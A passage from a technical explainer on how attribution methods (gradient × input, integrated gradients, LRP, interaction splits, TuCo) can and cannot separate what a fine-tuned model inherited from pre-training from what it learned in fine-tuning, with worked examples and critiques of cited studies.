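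Fine-tuned image generators also retain traces of their base model. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) describes an experiment that used LoRA to fine-tune two versions of Stable Diffusion, with separate runs on photographs and cartoon illustrations. The true base model was the closest match for 10 of 12 checkpoints. The base model explained 61% of the variation in the images' forensic features, while the style of the training pictures explained 24%. Content-related features varied with the training style instead.

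*TokenPrint* (2026) gives each language model 250 fixed questions and records which tokens its late layers favour. The method ranked the correct base model first or second for all five distilled DeepSeek-R1 models tested, but first only once, for an average rank of 1.8. This may be partly because models with similar training data resemble each other. Models trained separately on identical data had an average similarity of 0.48, compared with 0.39 for models fine-tuned from the same base. Correcting for differences in vocabulary reduced these figures to 0.35 and 0.33. Two models could therefore match closely on this measure because they share pre-training data, even if neither descends from the other.

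## Input attributions for fine-tuned models

A company may not have the time and access to compare a model's internals with those of its base model. To explain a single decision, it will more often use input attribution, which needs only the finished model. Masking one word at a time, as in the "lacklustre" example, requires running the model again for every word. Faster methods trace the output back through the network, but their results can depend heavily on how the developer trained the head.

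### Three ways to score the input

A classifier with a head on a backbone computes a number called a logit for each class c:

z_c(x) = w_c · f(x) + b_c

As before, f(x) is the backbone's representation of the input, and w_c and b_c belong to the head. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

Gradient × input multiplies each part of the input by the slope of the logit at that point:

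A_i = x_i · ∂z_c/∂x_i

For images, x_i is the value of a pixel, while for text it is the embedding of a token and the multiplication is a dot product. Because a slope describes only very small changes, the method can miss inputs that matter. Suppose a logit rises by the same amount as x until x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 3 the slope is zero, so the score is zero, although setting x to zero would lower the logit by 1.

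Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the slope along a straight path from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the real input:

A_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂z_c/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the same example, with a baseline of zero, the slope is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 after that, so the score is 3 × 1/3 = 1. The scores for all parts of the input add up to z_c(x) − z_c(x′).

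Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the logit and works backwards one layer at a time. At each layer, it divides the relevance R_j of every unit j among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / Σ_k a_k w_kj) R_j

In this basic rule, a_i is the activation of unit i and w_ij is the weight that connects it to unit j. Attention and other parts of a transformer need their own rules. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers. BiLRP explains why a backbone treats two inputs as similar, and can help to find inherited shortcuts.

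The choice of baseline can change the explanation of a prediction. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two digit classifiers that make identical predictions. One takes pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other takes the same images with values from −1 to 0, so zero means black for the first network and white for the second. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gave the two networks different heat maps, as did gradient × input and a method equivalent to LRP. When the baseline was a black image for both networks, integrated gradients gave them the same map. A fine-tuned image model normally keeps its base model's pixel encoding, so a company has to know that encoding to choose a sensible baseline.

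### Why the scores don't reveal the training stage

All three methods score the function that the backbone and head compute together. For gradient × input, the chain rule gives

A_i = x_i · (w_c · ∂f/∂x_i)

If the company froze the backbone, it knows that pre-training set ∂f/∂x_i, the backbone's sensitivity to the word, and that fine-tuning set w_c. But the score contains only their product. Suppose "lacklustre" raises a single disapproval feature in the backbone by 3 and the head multiplies that feature by 2, for a score of 6. A backbone that raised the feature by 1 and a head that multiplied it by 6 would give the same score. The company also can't split the 6 between the two stages, because the whole score would be zero if either factor were zero.

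With full fine-tuning, pre-training and fine-tuning both set the same weights, so the company can't even assign the factors to stages. Two classifiers with identical finished weights must get identical scores, however each learned the word. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) make the same point about every method that examines a single version of a model in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*. Separating the stages requires a second model or a different kind of score, such as one based on how words interact in both models.

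### Changes that softmax cancels

Even as a description of the finished model, a logit's attribution can be misleading. If a head adds the same amount g to every logit, softmax cancels it:

exp(z_c + g) / Σ exp(z_k + g) = exp(g) exp(z_c) / (exp(g) Σ exp(z_k)) = p_c

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function of the input, g, to every logit leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged, whatever g is. But it changes the gradient of every logit by the gradient of g. Someone could therefore give a classifier almost any gradient heat map without changing its predictions.

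Suppose the backbone passes two activations, (1, 1), to a head with two classes. Each activation's contribution to a class's logit is its value times its weight for that class.

| Head | Weights for class 1 | Weights for class 2 | Logits | Probability of class 1 | Attribution for class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | 2 and 0 | 0.88 | (2, 0) |
| After adding (0, 5) to both | (2, 5) | (0, 5) | 7 and 5 | 0.88 | (2, 5) |
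| After subtracting (2, 0) from both | (0, 0) | (−2, 0) | 0 and −2 | 0.88 | (0, 0) |

With the second head, most of the attribution goes to an activation that doesn't affect the choice between the classes. If that activation responds to grass, the heat map for "cow" will highlight the field. With the third head, class 1 gets no attribution, although the model assigns it the same probability as before.

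Training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, gives the head no reason to prefer one of these versions. The loss is −log p for the correct class, and its gradient for the weights of class c is

(p_c − y_c) f(x)

where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The values of p_c and y_c each add up to 1, so these gradients add up to zero across the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the sum of the weight vectors wherever the head's random starting values put it. Other optimisers can change the sum, and weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, will shrink it, but neither does so to improve the predictions.

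*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect by altering an image classifier. The alteration strongly distorted heat maps based on logits but did not change the classifier's outputs or the heat maps based on its probabilities.

Heat maps from ordinary classifiers nevertheless tend to look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a logit also reflects how typical the input is. In their interpretation, up to a constant,

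z_c(x) = log p(c | x) + log p(x)

The first term concerns the class and the second concerns the image itself. Training networks to model the images better made the gradients clearer and more informative, but accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. When a heat map neatly outlines an object, some of its clarity may therefore come from what the network has learned about images in general, not from how it classified this one.

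### How the head's training changes the heat map

In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in image models. They took backbones pre-trained in several ways, including on labelled, unlabelled and captioned images. They froze each backbone, trained new heads on it, and compared the heat maps from a wide range of attribution methods.

The main comparison was between cross-entropy and binary cross-entropy. Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. It converts each logit to a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), and the loss is

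−Σ_c [y_c log σ(z_c) + (1 − y_c) log(1 − σ(z_c))]

This loss does change when every logit shifts by the same amount, because it depends on the value of each logit separately. Suppose the image in the earlier example belongs to class 1. The original head gives class 2 a sigmoid probability of 0.50, which adds 0.7 to the loss. The head with (0, 5) added gives class 2 a probability of 0.993, which adds 5.0. Training would therefore push the head away from that solution.

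The researchers scored the heat maps by placing nine images of different classes in a 3 × 3 grid, using the attribution method to explain one of the classes, and measuring the share of the attribution that fell on the correct image. An even spread over the grid would score about 11%. Two equivalent heads, which give the same probabilities and therefore the same decisions, scored 65.7% and 11.9%. The first head's heat maps appeared to identify the right image reliably, while the second's were hardly better than chance.

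Heads trained with binary cross-entropy generally localised the class much better than heads trained with cross-entropy on the same backbone. Small heads with more than one layer also did better than linear ones. There were exceptions with gradient × input and with GradCAM, which builds its heat map from a late layer of the network, and tests that delete pixels gave mixed results. Gairola and colleagues found that how the head was trained affected the explanations much more than the kind of pre-training did, even though the head has less than 10% of the model's parameters.

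Every head on a given backbone received the same inherited features, so a scattered heat map isn't evidence that the backbone learned irrelevant features in pre-training. Anyone comparing two backbones by their heat maps should first train the heads on both the same way.

A better localisation score doesn't always mean a more accurate explanation. If a classifier uses the grass to recognise a cow, an accurate heat map would highlight the grass. Heads trained with different losses also compute different functions, so they may rely on different features. This objection doesn't apply to the pair of equivalent heads, because their probabilities are identical.

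### Explaining a difference between two logits

An obvious reply is to explain the difference between two logits. Softmax implies that

z₁ − z₂ = log(p₁ / p₂)

Two models with the same probabilities therefore have the same logit differences. With both gradient × input and integrated gradients, the attribution for the difference between two functions equals the difference between their attributions, so any term added to both functions cancels. All three heads in the table get the same attribution for the logit difference. It is (2, 5) − (0, 5) = (2, 0) for the second head and (0, 0) − (−2, 0) = (2, 0) for the third.

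Before running LRP's backward pass, Tan and colleagues subtract one class's output weights from the other's, which also removes the shared part. But LRP's scores depend on each layer's weights, so two networks that compute the same function in different ways can still get different heat maps.

For a classifier with two classes, such as the film-review model, explaining the difference solves the problem. With more classes, the attribution depends on which class is chosen for comparison. Suppose the activations are again (1, 1) and three classes have the weights (2, 1), (0, 1) and (2, 0). The attribution for class 1 is (2, 0) compared with class 2, so only the first activation matters, but (0, 1) compared with class 3, so only the second does.

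Any token in a language model's vocabulary can serve as a comparison. Tan and colleagues studied wrong answers by comparing the first wrong token with an alternative that would have steered the model back toward the correct answer. Under their strict criteria, they found a suitable pair in only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark.

Explaining the probability itself avoids the choice of a single alternative. Its gradient is

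∂p_c/∂x = p_c (∂z_c/∂x − Σ_k p_k ∂z_k/∂x)

The gradient of the probability compares class c with an average of all the classes, weighted by their probabilities, so anything added equally to every logit also cancels here. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) gives the example of an input that moves all the logits equally. The gradient of the probability is zero, as it should be, while the gradient of a single logit can be arbitrarily large. But the gradient of the probability almost vanishes when the model is confident. With two classes, it equals the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by p(1 − p), a factor that falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99.

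The order of the calculation matters as well. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, compare the scores for two possible labels, but for integrated gradients they first scale each set of scores to length one:

A₁/‖A₁‖ − A₂/‖A₂‖

This no longer removes a shared addition when it is applied to logits. For the second head in the table, it gives roughly (0.37, −0.07), so the irrelevant activation appears to count slightly against class 1. For the original head, the calculation is impossible because A₂ has length zero.

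A logit difference settles which output the company is explaining, but not which training stage was responsible for it.

### Following attributions from the base model onwards

One can also compute attributions for the base model and subtract them from the fine-tuned model's. *Delta-Audit* (2025) does this for any two versions of a classifier. It sets one feature at a time to a baseline value, records how much the margin for the chosen class falls in each version, and takes the difference.

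Ciaperoni and colleagues illustrate why it helps to compare a fine-tuned model with the original. They used LoRA to fine-tune an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 500 million parameters on bad medical advice. The original model recommended immediate care in 29% of urgent cases. This rate fell significantly after fine-tuning, but did not change significantly in a control model trained on correct advice. For one typical prompt, integrated gradients on the fine-tuned model alone highlighted "headache" most strongly. Subtracting the original model's scores showed that "mild" had gained the most importance, and it ranked first in three training runs with different seeds.

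This difference is a clue to what changed, but Ciaperoni and colleagues call it primarily correlational. They added up the scores over the words of the generated answer, so if the two models wrote different answers, part of the difference reflects the new wording rather than a new reliance on "mild". The original model was also already an assistant, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training.

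The film-review company would have a more basic problem, because its base model has no output for "negative" and so no logit to explain until someone adds a classification head or writes a prompt.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Pathologies of Pre-trained Language Models in Few-shot Fine-tuning*, added the head before any training. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on small samples of film reviews and other data, and explained 1,000 test predictions at each stage. Their method, Shapley sampling, adds words in many random orders and averages how much each one changes the output. To find the words that went with each label, they took the highest-scoring tokens from each explanation and calculated

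p(e, y) · log(p(y | e) / p(y))

where e is a token and y is the predicted label.

Before fine-tuning, BERT classified nearly every film review as positive, apparently because of common words unrelated to sentiment. Chen and colleagues call this a bias of the pre-trained model. But pre-trained BERT has no sentiment head, and a new head normally starts with random weights, so the bias may be weak evidence of what BERT learned in pre-training.

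Fine-tuning on nine reviews raised accuracy from 50% to 60%, but the words associated with negative predictions were still mostly common ones, such as stop words. With about ten times as many reviews, accuracy reached 85%, and words such as "bad" and "good" ranked near the top. After nine reviews, the distribution of important words had shifted much more for negative predictions than for positive ones (KL divergence of 2.26 versus 0.45).

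The formula makes common words look more important, because p(e, y) is larger for tokens that occur often. Even so, these results are a reason not to assume that every gain from a few examples comes from knowledge inherited from pre-training. Results on other datasets were mixed. The BERT model that scored 85% on film reviews scored 88% on Yelp reviews, which it had never seen, so the cues it used were not specific to films. But a model trained in the same way to judge whether one sentence follows from another dropped from 78% to 55% on a different dataset. This drop fits better with Chen and colleagues' view that the models had learned shallow patterns.

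A developer can avoid adding a new head by using a prompt. To classify a tweet, the model can use its output layer from pre-training to fill the gap in "It was ___" with "great" or "terrible". *Explaining Pre-Trained Language Models with Attribution Scores* (Zhou, Adel and colleagues, 2024) compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning in BERT and RoBERTa, using training sets that ranged from eight examples to the full data. It measured plausibility, which is how well the words highlighted by the attribution scores matched those that people had marked as the reason for the label.

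The prompted models gave significantly more plausible explanations when trained on little data, but the difference was no longer significant with the most data. Zhou and colleagues suggest that prompted models learn the task faster. This would make sense if the inherited output layer already links "great" to praise, while a new head has to learn the link from a handful of examples. However, two of the three prompting methods also updated all the model's weights, so the study doesn't compare trained models with untrained ones. One method searched for its own prompt and chose "ragged" and "soldiers" as the answers for the two kinds of tweet, though neither word has an obvious connection with sentiment.

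An explanation can also be plausible without being faithful to the model. Zhou and colleagues masked the highest-scoring words and measured how much performance fell, and the result depended on the attribution method. With Shapley sampling, the fine-tuned models had the more faithful explanations at every training size.

*Reasoning Stabilization Point* (Dhayalkar, 2026) tracks how attributions change during fine-tuning. Dhayalkar trains two small language models for five passes over the data and, after each pass, ranks the words in 500 test sentences by gradient × input. Drift is one minus the correlation between that ranking and the previous one. Drift fell early, and every run reached the "stabilization point" at the third pass.

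The exact timing of stabilization means little because it results from how stabilization is defined. Drift is measured at each pass from the second to the fifth, and the stabilization point is the first pass at which the average of two successive values is no higher than the median of all four. If drift falls steadily, the median is the average of the values at passes three and four, so the stabilization point is always pass three. The measurements also begin after the first pass, so they leave out the change from the base model to the first fine-tuned version.

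In a more informative experiment, Dhayalkar marked 80% of the training examples with a special token that gave away the label. The share of attribution on this token peaked around the third pass, while accuracy on clean sentences was only 1.7 to 4.6 points lower than in normal training. Attributions can thus reveal a shortcut that accuracy would not make obvious, at least when the examples studied contain it.

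Tan and colleagues followed a larger model, Olmo 3 7B Think, through its post-training. They collected cases where an early version failed to follow an instruction, such as a ban on commas, and used AttnLRP to explain why it preferred the wrong token to the right one. They repeated this with later versions from supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning. The preference for the wrong token weakened steadily. Attributions changed most during supervised fine-tuning, especially between steps 1,000 and 2,000, as the request and the answer so far contributed less to the mistake. Preference optimization shifted the attributions of all parts of the prompt further towards the right token, and reinforcement learning changed them less.

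The first version in this comparison had already been through 1,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning, so the results can't show what the model inherited from pre-training. Tan and colleagues also chose examples that the early version got wrong, which biases the comparison towards improvement, because a later version would probably have got some of them right even if the model had not improved overall. And because LRP divides up the preference for the wrong token, lower scores are partly another measure of the weakening of that preference.

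### Testing whether an attribution is faithful

An attribution is faithful if the parts of the input with high scores are the ones the model relies on. The usual test is to delete those parts and measure how much the output changes. If deleting the highest-scoring words barely changes the prediction, the attribution is probably unfaithful.

The test is flawed because deleting words creates unnatural inputs. A film review with half its words removed is unlike the texts in the model's training data. The output may then change because the text makes no sense, rather than because the missing words were important. This affects some models more than others, so it can distort a comparison between a fine-tuned model and one used as its developer released it.

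Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured this with Google's Gemma 2B. They compared a version that they had fine-tuned on the sentiment sentences of SST-2 with the developer's instruction-tuned version. They replaced between 10% and 50% of the tokens, starting with the most important, and counted a result as abnormal if the model found it less likely than 99% of the original sentences. These are the shares of abnormal texts when they ranked tokens by the size of the gradient:

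| Treatment of the important tokens | Fine-tuned on SST-2 | Instruction-tuned only |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| Replaced with a token for unknown words | 0.6% | 97.5% |
| Replaced with a mask token | 0.0% | 94.8% |
| Hidden from the model's attention | 0.1% | 80.9% |
| Rewritten by another language model | 1.1% | 1.4% |

The results also depended on the method used to rank tokens. With KernelSHAP, simple deletion produced abnormal text for the instruction-tuned model in 81.4% of cases.

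Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuning makes a model more resilient to damaged input. They cite earlier work in which fine-tuning reduced the general knowledge of language that a model needs to detect such damage. But the damaged sentences are equally unnatural for both models. The standard of normal text differs between models, and a model fine-tuned to label sentiment may simply have become worse at estimating how likely a sentence is. The near-zero figures therefore don't prove that deletion is a fair test of the fine-tuned model.

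The difference affects which attribution methods appear best. All the ways of removing tokens ranked the methods similarly for the fine-tuned model, but for the instruction-tuned model the rankings agreed only when another language model rewrote the important words. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh therefore propose testing attribution methods with such rewrites. An editor model replaces the words a method marks as important, keeping the text fluent while making it suggest a different label. The best method is the one whose marked words flip the prediction with the fewest changes.

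In attempts to flip the fine-tuned model's predictions on SST-2, one of the editors changed an average of 33.5% of the text when tokens were masked by gradient size, and 44.6% when they were chosen at random. For the instruction-tuned model, the figures were 41.4% and 44.8%. The search stopped at 50% whether or not the prediction had flipped, so high averages include many failures. On news articles, no attribution method consistently beat random choice for the instruction-tuned model. Explanations of a general-purpose model may be less reliable, but its predictions may also have been harder for the editors to flip.

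Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP did no better than random choice on the fine-tuned model. Only for these two methods did the researchers scale the scores to length one before subtracting, which can leave irrelevant tokens with a nonzero score. This may partly explain their poor results, and it could help explain why a related method, Shapley sampling, performed best in Zhou and colleagues' study.

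The rewriting test also has weaknesses. It needs a capable editor, which takes a lot of compute to run on long texts, and the editor may flip a prediction by exploiting a shortcut in the classifier. Another remedy is to retrain the classifier on texts with missing words so that such texts become normal input. Retraining also takes a lot of compute, and it produces a different classifier from the one the company wanted to explain.

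Deletion tests can also mislead if they measure different outputs in the two models. *Intriguing Properties of Visual-Language Model Explanations* (Agarwal, 2023) compared two classifiers built on CLIP, a model pre-trained on images with captions. One had no further training and chose the caption that best matched the image, such as "a photo of a doctor". The other had a new linear head on the same frozen image encoder. The test tracked each classifier's score as it removed the most important pixels. The area under this curve was smaller for the caption-matching classifier, by 18.5% on photographs of cars and 5.4% on photographs of people at work. Agarwal took this as a sign that its explanations were more faithful.

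But the score was the similarity between image and caption for one classifier and a softmax probability for the other. A score that starts at 0.3 will have a smaller area under its curve than one that starts at 0.9, even if the explanation is worse. The two heat maps also differ in what they explain, since the first concerns how well the image matches "doctor" and the second concerns how much better "doctor" fits than the other professions.

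Srinivas and Fleuret recommend that deletion tests measure the change in probability or accuracy rather than in a logit, since a logit can fall because the damaged image has become less typical of images in general. Accuracy is the safer of the two for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, because both models can be marked right or wrong on the same examples even when their scores are on different scales.

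## Splitting one prediction into inherited and newly learned parts

A company that has both the base model and its film classifier can run them on the same text. Researchers have proposed two ways to use such a pair to split a single prediction into inherited and newly learned parts. One splits the effects of words and word combinations on the output, and the other splits the vector that a language model builds up from layer to layer.

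### Interactions between words

Words often change each other's effect. "Bad" counts against a film and "not bad" counts slightly in its favour, so a single score for "bad" can't describe both. Jiang and colleagues therefore score groups of words as well as single words. They start from the classifier's confidence in the correct label,

v = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability of that label. A score of 0 means 50%, and a positive score means that the classifier favours the correct label. They mask some of the words, record v for the rest, and repeat this for every combination. The interaction of a group S is

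I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

The sum runs over every group T within S, including S itself and the empty group, and v(T) is the score when only the words in T are visible. Game theorists call this sum the Harsanyi dividend. It measures what the words in S contribute to the score together, beyond what the smaller groups within S already contribute.

Suppose the correct label for "not bad" is positive. A classifier built on the base model scores 0 when both words are masked, −0.2 for "not", −1.0 for "bad" and 0.3 for the whole phrase. The interaction of the pair is

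0.3 − (−0.2) − (−1.0) + 0 = 1.5

The fine-tuned model also scores 0 for the empty input, then −0.1, −2.0 and 0.4:

0.4 − (−0.1) − (−2.0) + 0 = 2.5

In both models, the combination outweighs the negative effect of "bad".

The score for the empty input and the interactions of all the groups add up exactly to the classifier's score. For the base model, that is 0 − 0.2 − 1.0 + 1.5 = 0.3. Any function of the words can be split into a sum like this, so the exact match is not evidence that the model computes with these groups. The more informative claim is that a few strong interactions are enough to approximate the output for every masked version of the input. Jiang and colleagues cite a proof that this holds for well-trained networks under certain conditions. They count an interaction as strong if it is more than 5% as large as the strongest one for that input.

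The amount of computation grows quickly with input size. Ten words have 1,024 combinations and twenty have more than a million, so Jiang and colleagues used only a small number of words or image patches from each input.

### Preserved, discarded and new

The base model has no output for sentiment. Jiang and colleagues freeze it and train a linear head on its last representation, using the same task as for the fine-tuned model. They then compare each interaction in this classifier with the same interaction in the fine-tuned model. If the two have the same sign,

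preserved = the smaller of |I_base| and |I_ft|

discarded = |I_base| − preserved

new = |I_ft| − preserved

If the signs differ, nothing counts as preserved. For "not bad", the split is:

| Words | Base | Fine-tuned | Preserved | Discarded | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| "bad" | −1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| "not" and "bad" together | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.0 |

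Fine-tuning raised the probability of the correct label only from 57% to 60%. It made "bad" twice as negative, but it also strengthened the effect of the combination by the same amount, which cancelled out the first change.

"New" here means added strength, even if the base classifier already had the same interaction. For example, the base classifier could already reverse "bad" after "not", and fine-tuning strengthened this. The formulas also don't correct for general changes in confidence, which can affect the split. If fine-tuning doubled every score and changed nothing else, half of the fine-tuned model's interaction strength would count as new. Halving every score would instead make half of the base classifier's strength count as discarded.

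The method suits "lacklustre" fairly well. The word is missing from the reviews, so a head on the frozen base model can respond to it only through the representation that pre-training produced. If the word scored −1.2 with this head and −1.5 in the fine-tuned model, 1.2 would count as preserved and 0.3 as new. The company would then know that the inherited representation was enough to give the word a negative score, but not whether the fine-tuned model reached its score in the same way. The fine-tuned model might now rely on "lack" as a separate token.

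### How much survived in practice

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned four image networks to recognise bird species, car models and everyday objects, and fine-tuned BERT and a smaller version of it on SST-2. When they applied the split to these models, they found that the models discarded more than twice as much interaction strength as they preserved. The models lost more of the complex interactions, which involve many words or patches, than of the simple ones, and most of what they learned in fine-tuning was also complex.

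They also trained networks of the same design from random weights on the task data alone. For each preserved interaction, they measured how much of its strength the new network had learned with the same sign. If such a network had an interaction of 0.6 for "not bad", it would have recovered 40% of the preserved 1.5. The average share recovered ranged from 13% to 45%, depending on the model and dataset.

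Comparing networks with and without pre-training provides some evidence about whether the preserved interactions came from pre-training. It suggests that the task data alone would not have produced most of them. However, the average weights weak and strong interactions equally, and weak interactions are probably the least stable. Two networks trained from scratch with different random seeds would also disagree to some extent, and their disagreement is the natural baseline for these figures. Some of the gap may also reflect better starting weights.

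The fine-tuned models also reached their final interactions sooner. Jiang and colleagues compared the interactions at each stage of training with those at the end. The similarity rose sharply and then levelled off in the fine-tuned models, while in the models trained from scratch it usually rose slowly and unevenly, then faster towards the end. Pre-training therefore seems to speed up the learning of new interactions, in addition to supplying some that were already learned.

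Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, tracked interactions in larger language models during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). These models produce text both before and after fine-tuning, so the researchers did not need to fit a head. They counted an interaction as removed only if it dropped out of the set of strong interactions altogether. Most removals happened early, within about the first 1,000 steps, and most of the removed interactions involved many words.

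The removed interactions looked like noise. Almost none of them also occurred, with the same sign, in a language model of a different design. In most cases, more than half of the preserved ones did. Zhang and colleagues also measured how far the effects in each group cancelled out:

ρ = |sum of all effects| / sum of their absolute sizes

ρ was close to zero for removed interactions. Predictions from the preserved interactions alone were better than those from the removed ones alone. After the early stage, training mostly added complex interactions that again differed from model to model, and the gap between training loss and test loss grew.

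Cancellation alone is weak evidence of noise. In the fine-tuned model's handling of "not bad", the effects are −0.1, −2.0 and 2.5, so ρ is 0.4 / 4.6, or 9%. Yet the combination has to cancel the effect of "bad" for the model to handle negation. The lack of overlap with other models is stronger evidence. If the same is true of the classifiers that Jiang and colleagues studied, much of what fine-tuning discarded may never have been useful knowledge. But Zhang and colleagues used LoRA throughout. Most of their starting models had also been through instruction tuning, so some of the interactions that fine-tuning removed could have come from earlier post-training.

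### How masking and the fitted head affect the split

Jiang and colleagues replace a masked word with a mask token, and a masked image pixel or patch with its average value across the dataset. The choice of replacement affects every interaction because each one includes scores for partly masked inputs. Suppose the base classifier scored −0.5 for the empty input instead of 0, with its other scores unchanged. The interaction of "not bad" would fall from 1.5 to 1.0, and the effect of "not" alone would change from −0.2 to +0.3. If the fine-tuned model still scored 0 for the empty input, the part of the pair's 2.5 that counted as new would rise from 1.0 to 1.5.

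The two models can also process the same mask differently. In pre-training, BERT learned to predict masked words. When "thumb" is masked in Jiang and colleagues' example sentence, "he has a green thumb", BERT's representation may already contain a prediction of "thumb". Some of the phrase's effect would then be attributed to the visible words, and the measured interaction would be smaller. Fine-tuning on complete sentences does not train the model to keep making these predictions. If it stops making them, some interactions will change even if it processes complete sentences just as before.

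The fitted head is another source of differences. With two classes, v is a weighted sum of the frozen representation's features plus a constant, so the head can only reweight interactions that the backbone has already computed. But the head learns those weights from the task's labels, so the "base" side of the comparison already includes some task training.

With more than two classes, the head can also create interactions. The score becomes

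v = z_c − log Σ exp(z_k)

where the sum runs over all the other classes. The logarithm of a sum is not additive, so two image patches can interact in v even if each changes every logit independently of the other. The bird and car datasets have many classes, so some of the interactions in those experiments may have arisen in this last step.

A head on a frozen backbone can also use only the features the base model already has, so it may give some weight to one that is only loosely related to sentiment, for lack of a better one. Full fine-tuning can build a better feature and stop relying on the old one. The split will then count the old feature as discarded knowledge, although the base model never used it to classify reviews.

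### The Tuning Contribution

*TuCo* (Tuning Contribution) introduced the second method, which needs neither masking nor a new head. If a layer F of the fine-tuned model takes the residual stream x as input, the next layer receives x + F(x).

The researchers run the fine-tuned model on a prompt and save the stream at every layer. They then feed each saved stream into the corresponding layer of the base model, B, and split the fine-tuned layer's output:

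F(x) = B(x) + [F(x) − B(x)]

The first term is the pre-training component and the remainder is the fine-tuning component. If P is the sum of the first terms over all layers and D is the sum of the remainders, the final state of the stream is

x_final = x_start + P + D

The Tuning Contribution compares the sizes of the two sums at the last token of the prompt, where the model chooses the next token:

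‖D‖ / (‖P‖ + ‖D‖)

Suppose P is (3, 4) and D is (0, 1). Their ordinary lengths are 5 and 1, so the ratio of D's length to the total is 1/(5 + 1), or 1/6. The paper's formal definition uses the sum of absolute values instead of ordinary length, which gives sizes of 7 and 1 and a ratio of 1/8. The whole calculation takes about as much computing as two runs of the model.

The two parts add up exactly because the remainder, D, is defined as whatever is left after subtracting the base layer's output. They would still add up if any other network of the same shape replaced the base model. The researchers motivate the split with an idealised case in which fine-tuning leaves the old circuits unchanged and adds new ones. In that case, D is the combined output of the new circuits. If fine-tuning changes an old circuit, D also includes the difference between that circuit's new and old outputs, so it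 doesn't correspond to a separate set of components.

### What the ratio predicts

The researchers prove that a small fine-tuning component keeps the two models' final states close together. Let β be the largest value that the ratio reaches after any layer, calculated over all the tokens. Then

‖x_ft − x_base‖ ≤ L · M · (1 + K)^L · β / (1 − β)

L is the number of layers, M is the largest output that a base layer can produce, and K limits how much that output can change when the input changes. The bound depends on β, the largest ratio after any layer, while the Tuning Contribution uses only the ratio after the last layer. If β is zero, the two final states are identical. For larger values, the bound may be too loose to be useful. With 32 layers and K = 1, the factor (1 + K)^L is about 4.3 billion.

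Experiments give better evidence that the component matters. The researchers multiplied it by a factor α in every layer:

x_next = x + B(x) + α [F(x) − B(x)]

The researchers tried seven values of α from 0.75 to 1.25 on nine chat models with up to 13 billion parameters. They tested the models on the 57 subjects of MMLU and on 23 sets of yes-or-no questions about topics such as political views and personality. For each subject or question set, they chose α using four fifths of the questions and measured its effect on the rest.

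Choosing α to increase agreement with the statements raised agreement by about 1.5 to 5 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Some increases were much larger, such as the 30.5-point rise in Llama 2 7B's agreement with statements of Christian belief. On MMLU, the same model gained 4.7 points in the humanities, while Gemma 7B hardly changed. Since only α varied, these experiments show that the fine-tuning component affects the models' answers, but they don't show that its size measures how much fine-tuning determined a particular answer.

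The researchers also compared 1,000 random passages of web text, each 97 tokens long, with conversations from a dataset for training chat assistants. The Tuning Contribution was usually higher for the conversations. It separated the two kinds of text with an AUC of at least 0.89 in eight of the nine models, and 0.63 in the ninth, Zephyr Gemma. This could be because chat prompts depend more on post-training, but it could also reflect differences in format, since the crosscoder results described earlier suggest that many chat-specific features respond mainly to the markers between turns. Prompts designed to get around a model's safety training generally lowered the Tuning Contribution.

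### Cancellation and altered inputs

A lay summary of *TuCo* presents the result as a simple percentage of how much the instruction data shaped a response. A small model shows why this can mislead. Suppose the residual stream is a single number that starts at 0. In the first layer, the base model adds 1 and the fine-tuned model adds 3. In the second layer, the base model adds twice the number it receives, and the fine-tuned model adds twice the number it receives minus 2.

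| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training component | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning component | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned model's stream after the layer | 3 | 7 | |
| Base model's own stream after the layer | 1 | 3 | |

The Tuning Contribution is 0 / (7 + 0), or zero. Yet fine-tuning changed the final result from 3 to 7.

The method went wrong in two ways. First, the fine-tuning components of the two layers had opposite signs and cancelled, although the first had already affected the second layer's input. Second, the base version of the second layer received 3, which the base model would never have produced there. It doubled the 2 that fine-tuning had added, and the method attributed the result to pre-training. In a real model with dozens of layers, the effects of fine-tuning in the early layers can pass through many base layers in this way.

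The researchers deliberately accept some cancellation. They add up the outputs before measuring their combined size so that the shares of pre-training and fine-tuning always total 100%. Using β instead would attribute the whole prediction to a fine-tuning component that dominated after the first layer, even if pre-training contributed just as much later.

An obvious alternative is to run each model separately and compare the final states:

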